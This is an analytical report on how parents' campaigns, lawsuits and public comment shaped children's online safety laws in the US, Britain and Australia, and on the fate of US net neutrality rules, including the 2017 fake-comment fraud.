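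**Company lobbying.** Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company, and children's safety was among its subjects. *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta helped derail KOSA in 2024 and kept opposing it in 2025. OpenAI, however, endorsed the Senate bill in May 2026, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). Meta reportedly dropped its opposition that year as part of a proposed deal that would also have blocked state AI laws and made Apple and Google check users' ages in their app stores. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said Meta would accept a duty of care in return for "their pound of flesh".

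Civil-liberties groups object to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on free-speech grounds, arguing that a platform cannot easily separate its design from what people post on it. A company that could be liable for a teenager's depression or eating disorder might remove any discussion of those subjects, including advice on recovery. Some LGBTQ groups feared that officials would use the bill against material about gender and sexuality. In early 2024 the sponsors narrowed the bill's duty of care and left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission rather than state attorneys general, and several large LGBTQ organizations dropped their opposition. Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of the sponsors, says KOSA regulates design and is "content neutral". That is plausible for autoplay but less so for recommendation algorithms, which select what people see.

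The EFF also argues that both bills would lead to age checks for everyone. The House bill says it does not require them, but the EFF's Joe Mullin points out in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that a company that can be punished for failing to protect teenagers has to find out which users are teenagers.

**Disagreement between the chambers.** Nearly every member of Congress wants to be seen protecting children, and the House bill let 267 of them vote to do so without accepting a duty of care, the provision companies disliked most. An industry source in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) said companies preferred the House's "reasonable" standard because it was more familiar. Public pressure got children's safety onto the agenda, but few voters will compare the two standards. The wording that determines how much a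 law would cost companies therefore remained what Culpepper calls quiet politics, as it did with federal privacy bills. Some House members also sincerely doubt that a duty of care would survive in court.

Senators also have competing priorities. Cruz supports KOSA, but he and the Democrat Brian Schatz used Meta's settlement with the states to promote a different bill, which would keep children under 13 off social media (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz*).

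**Preemption.** Feiner (2026) reported that an early version of the KIDS Act would have overridden state laws, and that more than 40 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it. The June compromise made the federal standard a minimum, which removed much of that objection. But the White House wanted limits on state AI laws in return for supporting KOSA, and Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) describes talks with Blackburn on a package that would have combined the two. Children's advocates were uncomfortable with the trade, and White House officials disagreed about how far the limits should go. Supporters of an unpopular bill may try to attach it to a popular one, which can slow the popular bill down.

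### State laws and the First Amendment

State legislatures acted sooner. In 2022 California adopted a design code, modeled on a British one, that required companies to assess the risks their products posed to children. In 2023 Utah became the first state to pass a law requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts, and several others, mostly in the South, followed. Florida barred children under 14 from many platforms in 2024. The same year, California and New York restricted the personalized feeds that platforms could show minors without parental consent.

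NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued over most of these laws. It mainly argues that they violate the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors under that amendment. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test called strict scrutiny. Parental-consent laws often failed this test because they kept teenagers from large amounts of lawful speech and made adults prove their age.

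Judges became more receptive to these laws in 2025. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, using a more lenient test. In August it let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while NetChoice's lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A federal appeals court let Florida enforce its law in November.

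At the end of 2025, twelve prominent laws that NetChoice had challenged stood as follows, excluding laws on pornography sites and app stores.

| Status | Number | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 6 | California's design code; age-check or parental-consent laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Ohio and Utah |
| Partly blocked | 2 | California's law on personalized feeds (SB 976); Texas's SCOPE Act |
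| In force | 4 | Florida's, Mississippi's and Tennessee's social media laws; Maryland's design code |

Outcomes depended a great deal on which court heard the case. Mississippi's and Florida's results came from two conservative appeals courts, while judges elsewhere blocked similar laws. The type of law also seems to matter. California's law on feeds regulates a feature and leaves children free to read whatever they look for, and most of it survived an early challenge. In August 2026 a federal judge refused a request by Meta, Google and TikTok to suspend it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Ninth Circuit also revived California's design code in March, according to Machine Herald's *Congress Converges on Children's Online Safety as House Passes KIDS Act* (2026), an AI-written article that is unreliable on some other details. These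 rulings make a federal duty of care a little more likely to survive in court, since it also concerns design.

States have kept legislating despite the lawsuits. Nebraska began enforcing a design code in July 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 children's safety bills that month, one of which bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features it defines as addictive. Other states want app stores to check users' ages. Alabama's law takes effect in January 2027, but Louisiana has postponed its own until July 2027, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026).

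Laws also do not protect anyone as soon as they pass. New York's governor signed its law on feeds in June 2024, but the attorney general did not propose detailed rules until more than a year later, and platforms did not have to comply until after those rules were final.

### The trials of 2026

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Families and states therefore sued over the companies' own conduct, such as designing addictive apps and misleading the public about the risks. Haugen's documents helped them bring these cases. A bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the first articles, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023.

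In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The sum was trivial for both companies, but thousands of similar cases were pending, and the verdict showed that a jury would accept the argument that the platforms were negligently designed. Lau and colleagues reported that in August the Ninth Circuit, ruling on procedural grounds, let over 3,000 such cases go ahead against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap.

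New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought a separate case accusing Meta of misleading the public and failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its products in the state. Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day. It must also hide like counts by default and restrict notifications at night and during school hours. Meta said it would appeal.

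The largest result came from the federal case, in which Meta went on trial against four states in Oakland, California, on August 18. Eight days later it settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Unless a parent decides otherwise, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m. An outside auditor will check compliance every year for five years. On the day the deal was announced, the judge approved it for the 29 states in her case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

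Some of these terms are stricter than anything in KOSA, which sets no daily limit. They are also binding, because a court can enforce them. But they apply only to Meta, and Blackburn, in *After Meta's Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online*, objects that Meta must keep the safety measures for only ten years. The states tried to extend the terms to other companies by making about $5.3 billion of the payment depend on YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopting comparable limits and paying a matching sum. This gives the states a reason to pursue those companies, and Meta has publicly urged them to join.

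The settlement also changed what Meta wants from Congress. A company official told reporters that legislation would have been better because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". Companies that must follow a rule often want their rivals to follow it too, which is why food companies turned to Congress after Vermont passed its labeling law. The lawsuits may therefore do more than another hearing would to get a federal law passed, though Meta will want the version that costs it least.

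The lawsuits depended more on lawyers, internal documents and elected attorneys general than on mass protest. Parents were still essential, because they brought many of the cases and their campaign made the issue attractive to officials in both parties. Without the leaked documents and the families, a settlement of this kind in 2026 would have had perhaps a 10% chance. With them, the chance may have been 40% when the states sued, and no higher because judges could easily have found that Section 230 barred the claims.

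### Chatbots and children

Parents won laws on AI companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, much sooner. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT, killed himself. Both families testified in the Senate that September.

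In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which Garcia had supported. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine, and to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue, a right that Californians never got in their general privacy law. But on the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had lobbied heavily against. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the product could foreseeably harm them in specified ways.

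In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which adds parental controls and outside child-safety audits. Adam's parents had sued only 13 months earlier, whereas KOSA has been before Congress for almost five years. California needed only one legislature and one governor to agree, and both had already approved similar laws. The product was also new, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reason to cooperate while it was defending lawsuits. There was also the threat of a popular vote, because the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and OpenAI had filed rival ballot initiatives on the subject. They merged the initiatives in January 2026, but it is unclear how much this influenced the second law.

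Congress has moved faster on chatbots than it did on social media, but has not finished legislating. The KIDS Act would require parental controls for chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act on the same day as KOSA, and the CHATBOT Act would require teenagers to get a parent's consent to open an account, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also require companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and to notify the parent if the minor's account is linked to a parent's.

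### Outcomes for children's online safety

| Question | Congress | State laws | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | No. Each chamber has backed a different bill. | Yes, in many states since 2022. | Yes. Court orders and a settlement bind Meta. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | The House bill drops the duty of care. The Senate bill keeps it. | Partly. Some laws regulate design, but many rely on age checks or parental consent. | Largely for Meta, including time limits and an outside auditor. Other platforms have not accepted the same terms. |
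| Did officials enforce it? | No law to enforce. | Unevenly. Judges had blocked six of twelve prominent laws at the end of 2025. | Too early to judge. Meta plans to appeal the New Mexico order. |
| Did it last? | No law to preserve. | Uncertain while appeals continue, though recent rulings have favored states more often. | Meta's safety measures under the settlement run for ten years. |

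## Children's online safety laws in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have passed national laws like those American parents have sought from Congress since 2022. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to protect children from harmful material. Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, and Britain plans to adopt the same age limit in May 2027. Both countries have found enforcing the laws much harder than passing them.

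### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. Her family later found that Instagram had been showing her posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that Instagram had helped kill his daughter. Other bereaved parents came forward, and within weeks Instagram promised to remove graphic images of self-harm.

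Ministers published an internet safety strategy a month before Molly died and promised a law in May 2018, eight months before her father's interview. Russell's campaign therefore cannot explain why Britain chose to legislate, but it could still affect what the law covered. In April 2019 the government published a white paper setting out its planned legislation. It proposed a duty of care for platforms, enforced by an independent regulator and covering some legal material, such as posts encouraging self-harm.

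The bill took four and a half more years, during which three prime ministers left office. In July 2022 the government paused it during a Conservative leadership contest in which several candidates attacked its rules on legal material as a threat to free speech. That September the coroner at Molly's inquest concluded that she had died while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, liked or shared in her last six months, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

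Two months later the government dropped the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults. It kept the equivalent duties for children, which Russell's campaign and the inquest had made very hard to remove. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative members of Parliament threatened to vote against their own government, which then agreed that managers could face prison for persistently ignoring the regulator's orders on child safety. Bereaved parents also won a provision that helps coroners get a dead child's data from platforms. The bill became law in October 2023.

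Besides the adult duties, campaigners lost the single duty of care, which the Act replaced with a long list of specific duties. A company that follows the regulator's codes of practice counts as complying. The Molly Rose Foundation, which Molly's family set up, complains that this lets companies follow a checklist without dealing with dangers it omits. Britain would probably have passed some online safety law by 2025 without the parents' campaign (perhaps a 75% chance, against 90% with it). The campaign had more influence on how strictly the law protects children than on whether one passed.

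### Ofcom's fines

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The main duties to protect children have applied since July 2025. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000 between them.

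Ofcom began with small services that posed particular risks, most of them based overseas. Some have arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement, for instance by incorporating in places where the company register reveals little about owners. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site in Britain, but only while the site is breaking the rules, so a site that blocks British visitors can ignore its fine. Griffiths asked the committee to consider closing this gap.

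A company may change its product and still refuse to pay a fine, so unpaid fines do not prove that the Act has failed. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and many have British assets that a court could seize. Ofcom has only recently begun to scrutinise some of them. It opened an investigation into Pornhub's owner in September. In October it was still investigating X over its chatbot Grok and had begun receiving quarterly reports on how X handles suspected hate and terrorist content.

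### Britain's second campaign, for a minimum age

Many parents thought the Act did too little. Smartphone Free Childhood, a parents' group founded in 2024, asked its members to write to their representatives. By January 2026, more than 60 Labour members of Parliament were urging their own government to ban social media for under-16s. That month, the House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a ban. Ministers, who had resisted the idea, opened a consultation in March.

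The British government's consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). Nine in ten parents who responded supported a ban, but this probably overstates support among all parents because consultations attract people with strong views. Two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms, a weaker position than supporting the government's ban. A petition against the ban collected 217,682 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Do not ban social media for under 16s*.

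Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced Britain's ban on social media for under-16s on June 15, 2026. His successor, Andy Burnham, kept the plan, and the government put the regulations before Parliament on December 8. In *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*, Smalley (2026) expects Parliament to approve them. From May 26, 2027, platforms will have to use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s out. The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Discord and Pinterest, but not messaging apps, according to *Childhood first* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). The government also promises further rules by May to restrict livestreaming by children and contact from strangers. Under the June plans, AI chatbots that simulate sexual relationships will have a minimum age of 18.

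Pressure from parents won this binding ban, but Ian Russell, the best-known bereaved father in the country, did not want it and had asked for a different rule. In January 2026 the Molly Rose Foundation and the children's charity NSPCC joined other groups in opposing the ban, arguing that it would give parents a false sense of safety and that the government should make platforms safer for the children who use them.

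### How Australia chose 16 as the minimum age

Australia's campaign began in May 2024, when Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, which owns many of the country's biggest newspapers, launched a series called "Let Them Be Kids" that called for a minimum age of 16 for social media. A radio host, Michael Wipfli, helped start a separate campaign, 36 Months, named after the three years it wanted to add to the platforms' usual minimum age of 13. More than 100,000 people signed its petition. Bereaved parents told their stories in the papers and to ministers.

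State premiers took up the demand. Peter Malinauskas of South Australia acted after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, in which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Malinauskas asked a former chief justice to draft a state law with a minimum age of 14. In June the federal opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a national ban for under-16s. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September that the government would legislate a minimum age, and in November settled on 16.

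Parliament then passed the bill in eight days. Ministers introduced it on November 21, 2024, and a Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment. The committee received about 15,000 submissions and held one short hearing. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19, with final passage on November 29. A YouGov poll that month found 77% support for the ban, up from 61% in August.

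In 2023 the Australian government declined to require age checks even for pornography, because it thought the technology was not ready. The campaign by newspapers, parents and premiers may have raised the chance of a national minimum age of 16 by the end of 2024 from perhaps 10% to 60%. Much of that increase came from the opposition leader's promise, because the government risked looking weaker than its rival if it waited.

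### The ban's first year

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and it does not penalise children or their parents. *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports that platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts by June 2026. *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year.

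These totals exaggerate the change in children's lives, because one child can hold several accounts and open new ones. Five million is about two for every Australian aged 8 to 15. A better measure comes from a two-year study by the eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the ban, that surveyed more than 4,000 people. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December 2025 to 42.1% in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. So about one in five children who had accounts no longer did, but most of them could apparently still watch videos or scroll without one.

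Other figures look worse for the ban. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) cites government research finding that seven in ten underage children had kept accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. It also cites a June study in the *British Medical Journal* in which 85% of participants aged 12 to 17 were still using restricted platforms, but 16- and 17-year-olds may legally hold accounts, so this figure is a poor measure of evasion.

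The regulator blames the platforms for weak age checks, but the government's lawyer told the High Court in November that it was unclear whether the technology or the platforms' use of it was at fault. The regulator began investigating five platforms in March, and in October the communications minister said the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). In early December, the regulator was still investigating and had not issued a fine.

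In June the Australian government moved to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In November, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gave A$99 million as the current maximum, although ABC News was still quoting A$49.5 million.

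Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law on November 3 and 4 and has yet to rule. The constitution has no bill of rights, but judges have found in it an implied freedom of political communication. The Digital Freedom Project, a libertarian group, argues that the ban takes this freedom from millions of young people. Reddit makes a similar argument and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. The government calls the burden on this freedom modest, since children can still view some content without an account. That access may help the government in court, but it is also a weakness in the ban as a safety measure.

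### Did public pressure produce a bad law?

Many experts thought Australia had legislated too quickly on weak evidence. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other specialists signed an open letter that called a ban too blunt an instrument. A parliamentary inquiry into social media had just finished without recommending a ban. Most studies of teenagers find only a small correlation between social media use and poor mental health, which may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. The signatories also warned that a ban would cut off isolated children from support and reduce the platforms' incentive to make their services safer for children who remained. AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reported that Reddit's lawyer told the High Court the law was "ill thought out".

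Supporters can reply that governments often have to act before the evidence is conclusive, and that nobody could measure the effects of a national ban until a country tried one. Australia's law left a year for preparation, during which the government tested age-checking technology, and it requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. A slower process does not guarantee a better result. Britain spent more than four years on its Act and then decided it also needed a minimum age.

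The reply makes a good case for trying a ban but does little to justify giving the public only a day to comment on it. Critics predicted that children would evade the ban or use platforms without accounts, and a few more months would have given legislators time to address these problems. Drawing on Australia's experience, Britain plans to require stronger age checks and to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts. It is still unknown whether the ban has improved children's mental health.

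### Why these countries acted when Congress did not

A government that controls the lower house in Britain or Australia can pass a bill without the supermajority usually needed in the US Senate. Britain's law was long delayed because Conservatives disagreed among themselves. Labor had no majority in the Australian Senate, but the opposition wanted the same law. Australia's states also asked for a national rule, whereas American states have had to defend their own laws against preemption.

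Courts have also been less of an obstacle than in the United States, where judges have blocked many state laws under the First Amendment, sometimes before they took effect. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament such as the Online Safety Act, but they can quash regulations, so the minimum age will be easier to challenge. Australian judges can overturn a law, but the ban has stayed in force while the High Court considers it.

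Politicians could also attack the platforms without offending a major local industry, because the companies are mostly American and employ relatively few people in either country. But foreign companies are harder to punish. The online forum 4chan, for example, responded to Ofcom's demands by suing the regulator in an American court.

Newspapers also had a commercial dispute with the platforms, which had taken much of their advertising. In Australia, a 2021 law had pushed Meta and Google to pay publishers for news. Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals, and News Corp's campaign began two months later. The volume of coverage partly reflected this dispute, so article counts would overstate how much of the pressure came from the public. The timing does not prove that money was the motive, however, and News Corp's readers were clearly worried about their children. British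 newspapers also supported regulation, and the Online Safety Act exempts their journalism.

### Countries following Australia

Dozens of countries and the European Union have adopted similar bans or are working on them, according to *Under pressure from Australia* (Smalley, 2026). Greece has passed a law for under-15s, The Express Tribune reports. France has been considering one, and Denmark and Malaysia announced plans in late 2025. Governments began copying Australia's ban before anyone knew how well it worked, which suggests that its popularity persuaded them more than its results. If the High Court strikes it down, they will lose their main example, although the ruling would not bind them.

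### Outcomes in Britain and Australia

| Question | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes, the Online Safety Act in 2023. Regulations for a minimum age of 16 are before Parliament. | Yes, a minimum age of 16, passed in November 2024. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Partly. The Act kept duties to protect children but dropped the single duty of care and most protection for adults. | Yes, including the age of 16. |
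| Did officials enforce it? | Yes, mostly against small overseas services, which have paid very little. | Weakly so far. Platforms removed millions of accounts, but most under-16s still use social media. |
| Did it last? | So far, and the government is adding to it. | So far. The government has sought higher fines, but the High Court could overturn the law. |

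## Net neutrality rules in the United States

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access, such as Comcast and AT&T, should treat all lawful traffic alike. A provider that follows it does not block or slow particular websites and apps, or charge their owners for faster delivery.

Supporters of net neutrality needed only three votes on the five-member Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whereas campaigners for children's safety needed an act of Congress. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, after millions of people had written to the agency. The FCC repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Several states have their own rules, and California's are the strongest.

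### The 2014 proposal and the 2015 order

US law treats telecommunications services, such as telephone lines, as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. It regulates information services only lightly, and for years the FCC put internet access in that category. In January 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the FCC's 2010 net neutrality rules. It held that the agency could impose such rules only on common carriers.

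In May 2014 the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, a former lobbyist for the cable and wireless industries, proposed new rules that left internet access in the more lightly regulated category. The rules would have barred providers from blocking websites but allowed "commercially reasonable" deals to deliver some of them faster. The FCC also sought comment on whether to reclassify internet access as a telecommunications service, which campaigners wanted. In June the comedian John Oliver explained the dispute on television and urged viewers to comment, and the FCC's website had trouble handling the traffic. In September, Netflix, Reddit and other sites displayed loading symbols to show users what a slow lane might look like. By the time the comment period closed that month, the FCC had received about 3.7 million comments, a record.

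On November 10, 2014, President Obama publicly asked the FCC to reclassify internet access. He could not order it to, because the FCC is an independent agency. In February 2015 the commission's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to reclassify it and to ban internet providers from blocking traffic, slowing it or giving it priority for payment.

Obama's statement probably decided the matter. In 2016 Republican staff on a Senate committee used FCC emails to argue that the agency had been drafting a weaker "hybrid" order until he spoke. The staff wanted to show that the White House had interfered, but press reports from October 2014 also described a hybrid plan. It is harder to tell how much the comments influenced Obama, who had promised to support net neutrality when he first ran for president. The court ruling of January 2014 had also made reclassification the safest legal basis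 for strict rules. A Democratic FCC would very likely have adopted some rule even without the campaign. As a rough estimate, the campaign raised the chance of full reclassification from 30% to 60%.

### The repeal of 2017

President Trump made Ajit Pai, who had voted against the 2015 order, chairman of the FCC in January 2017. Within two weeks Pai closed an inquiry into whether AT&T and Verizon were unfairly exempting their own video services from customers' data limits. In December the commission voted 3 to 2 to repeal the rules. That month a University of Maryland survey gave voters arguments from both sides and found that 83% opposed the repeal, including 75% of Republicans.

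FCC commissioners do not face voters, and few Republican voters were likely to change their vote over internet regulation. Opponents of the repeal then turned to Congress. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, but the Republican leaders of the House never held a vote. After Democrats won control of the House, it passed a bill in April 2019 to restore the rules, but the Republican leaders of the Senate did not bring it to a vote.

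Some of the same groups had done much better in 2012 against two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills, which the film and music industries strongly supported, would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and others to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for a day, and Google covered its logo and collected about seven million signatures against the bills. More than a dozen senators came out against PIPA within a day, and by January 20 the leaders of both chambers had shelved the bills. Large websites and their users both opposed the legislation, the sites could reach those users directly, and they only had to keep a bill from passing. In 2017 the richest companies most directly affected were internet providers,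 which wanted the repeal, and Netflix's chief executive had said that spring that net neutrality was no longer the company's main battle.

### Why an agency could reverse itself so easily

Only Congress can repeal a statute, but a new administration can undo an agency's rule by the procedure that created it, and until 2024 the courts made this easier. Under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The communications statute was ambiguous about internet access. The D.C. Circuit therefore upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal, although they contradicted each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

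President Biden's FCC could not act quickly, because the Senate did not confirm a third Democratic commissioner until September 2023. The agency restored the rules in April 2024. Two months later, the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Providers had already sued over the new order, and the Sixth Circuit appeals court suspended it before it took effect.

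On January 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit struck the order down in *In re* (2025). The judges held that providers offer customers the "capability" of retrieving information, which is how the statute defines an information service, and rejected the FCC's argument that providers merely carry data. They wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton had noted earlier in the case that the FCC had treated providers as common carriers for only three of the previous 28 years.

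The ruling makes it much harder for a future Democratic majority at the FCC to restore the rules, since the commission would have to persuade judges that the Sixth Circuit misread the statute. Congress could settle the question by amending the law. Other agencies that apply an old statute to a new technology now face the same risk that judges will reject their interpretation. Public interest groups called the ruling "spectacularly wrong", according to Law360, but in August 2025 they decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Blake Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Communications Daily (*Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling*, 2025) that they probably had little to gain by appealing and little to lose by waiting.

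### How California's law survived

California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener. In June an Assembly committee removed important protections from the bill, but after a public outcry legislators agreed within weeks to restore them. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on September 30, and the Trump administration sued the same day.

The FCC's repeal of the federal rules helped California's net neutrality law survive. The FCC had also tried to forbid state net neutrality rules, but in 2019 the D.C. Circuit struck down that part of its order, reasoning that an agency that says it has no power to regulate internet access cannot stop states from regulating it. The Biden administration dropped the federal lawsuit against California's law in February 2021, the law took effect in March, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the internet providers' challenge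 in 2022. The law forbids letting companies pay to exempt their content from customers' data limits. AT&T ended its program for such payments nationwide and blamed California. The Sixth Circuit's ruling that the FCC lacks authority to impose net neutrality rules also makes it unlikely that the agency can override state laws.

In late 2025, the second Trump administration instead changed the terms of a broadband program that Congress had created in 2021, so that states accepting the money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules and any rules that affect internet prices. California's share is $1.4 billion, enough to connect 270,000 people. According to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, the state's rules would be unenforceable for 14 years if it accepts the money. The EFF's Trendacosta and Liu (2026), in *California*, urged residents to ask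 Governor Gavin Newsom to defend the law.

Newsom accepted the federal broadband money in November 2026 and said California would stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). California's utilities commission disputed the funding terms in a letter, but it did not sway the federal agency that runs the program (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). If the terms hold, the administration will have blocked the law without an act of Congress or a ruling that federal law overrides it.

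### Fake comments in 2017

The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, about six times as many as in 2014. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021) reported the totals in *New York Attorney General*.

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For |
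| A 19-year-old college student in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against |

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. Internal documents described the aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover". The group hired six firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. The firms were supposed to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but made up responses using real people's names without their consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One firm copied personal details that had been stolen by hackers and posted online.

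James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the organizers had ignored warning signs. Three of the firms behind the fake comments agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million. Fluent, the largest of them, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments. Three more firms agreed in 2023 to pay a total of $615,000, based on the amounts reported in Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023).

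The industry's fake comments to the FCC cost about 50 cents each. Mactaggart's campaign in California spent almost ten times as much per signature on its privacy petition. Election officials checked those signatures against voter records, but nobody checked the FCC comments this way.

The fake comments probably did not change the result. Pai had opposed the rules since 2015, and the FCC said it weighed the substance of comments, not their number. But the fraud made the comment totals useless as evidence of public opinion, even for the side most people supported. In 2018 Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, isolated about 800,000 comments with distinctive wording, which were unlikely to be form letters or fakes, and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal.

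### Do mass comment campaigns change rules?

The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord tested this in *Policy Influence*, using data on 44,774 proposed federal rules that together received more than 58 million comments between 2005 and 2020. Judge-Lord's team closely studied 31 randomly chosen rules on which someone ran a mass comment campaign, and 45 on which the same organizations commented without one. They grouped the organizations into 256 coalitions, some with only one member, and scored each from −2 to 2, depending on whether the final rule moved toward what the coalition wanted or away from it.

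Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns made coalitions more successful. The best predictor of success was whether a coalition already agreed with the agency. Coalitions that supported the draft rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it. Public interest coalitions that ran campaigns scored about a point lower than those that did not, but this does not show that campaigns backfire. Advocacy groups often campaign when they expect to lose, because campaigning brings in members and donors, and much of the gap came from campaigns against rules of the first Trump administration.

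The study probably understates what campaigns can do. It may miss cases where an agency softens a draft because it expects protests, and its sample leaves out proposals that agencies withdrew, which would be a campaign's biggest success. Only 46 of the coalitions ran campaigns, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. The FCC, which has its own comment system, is not among the agencies listed.

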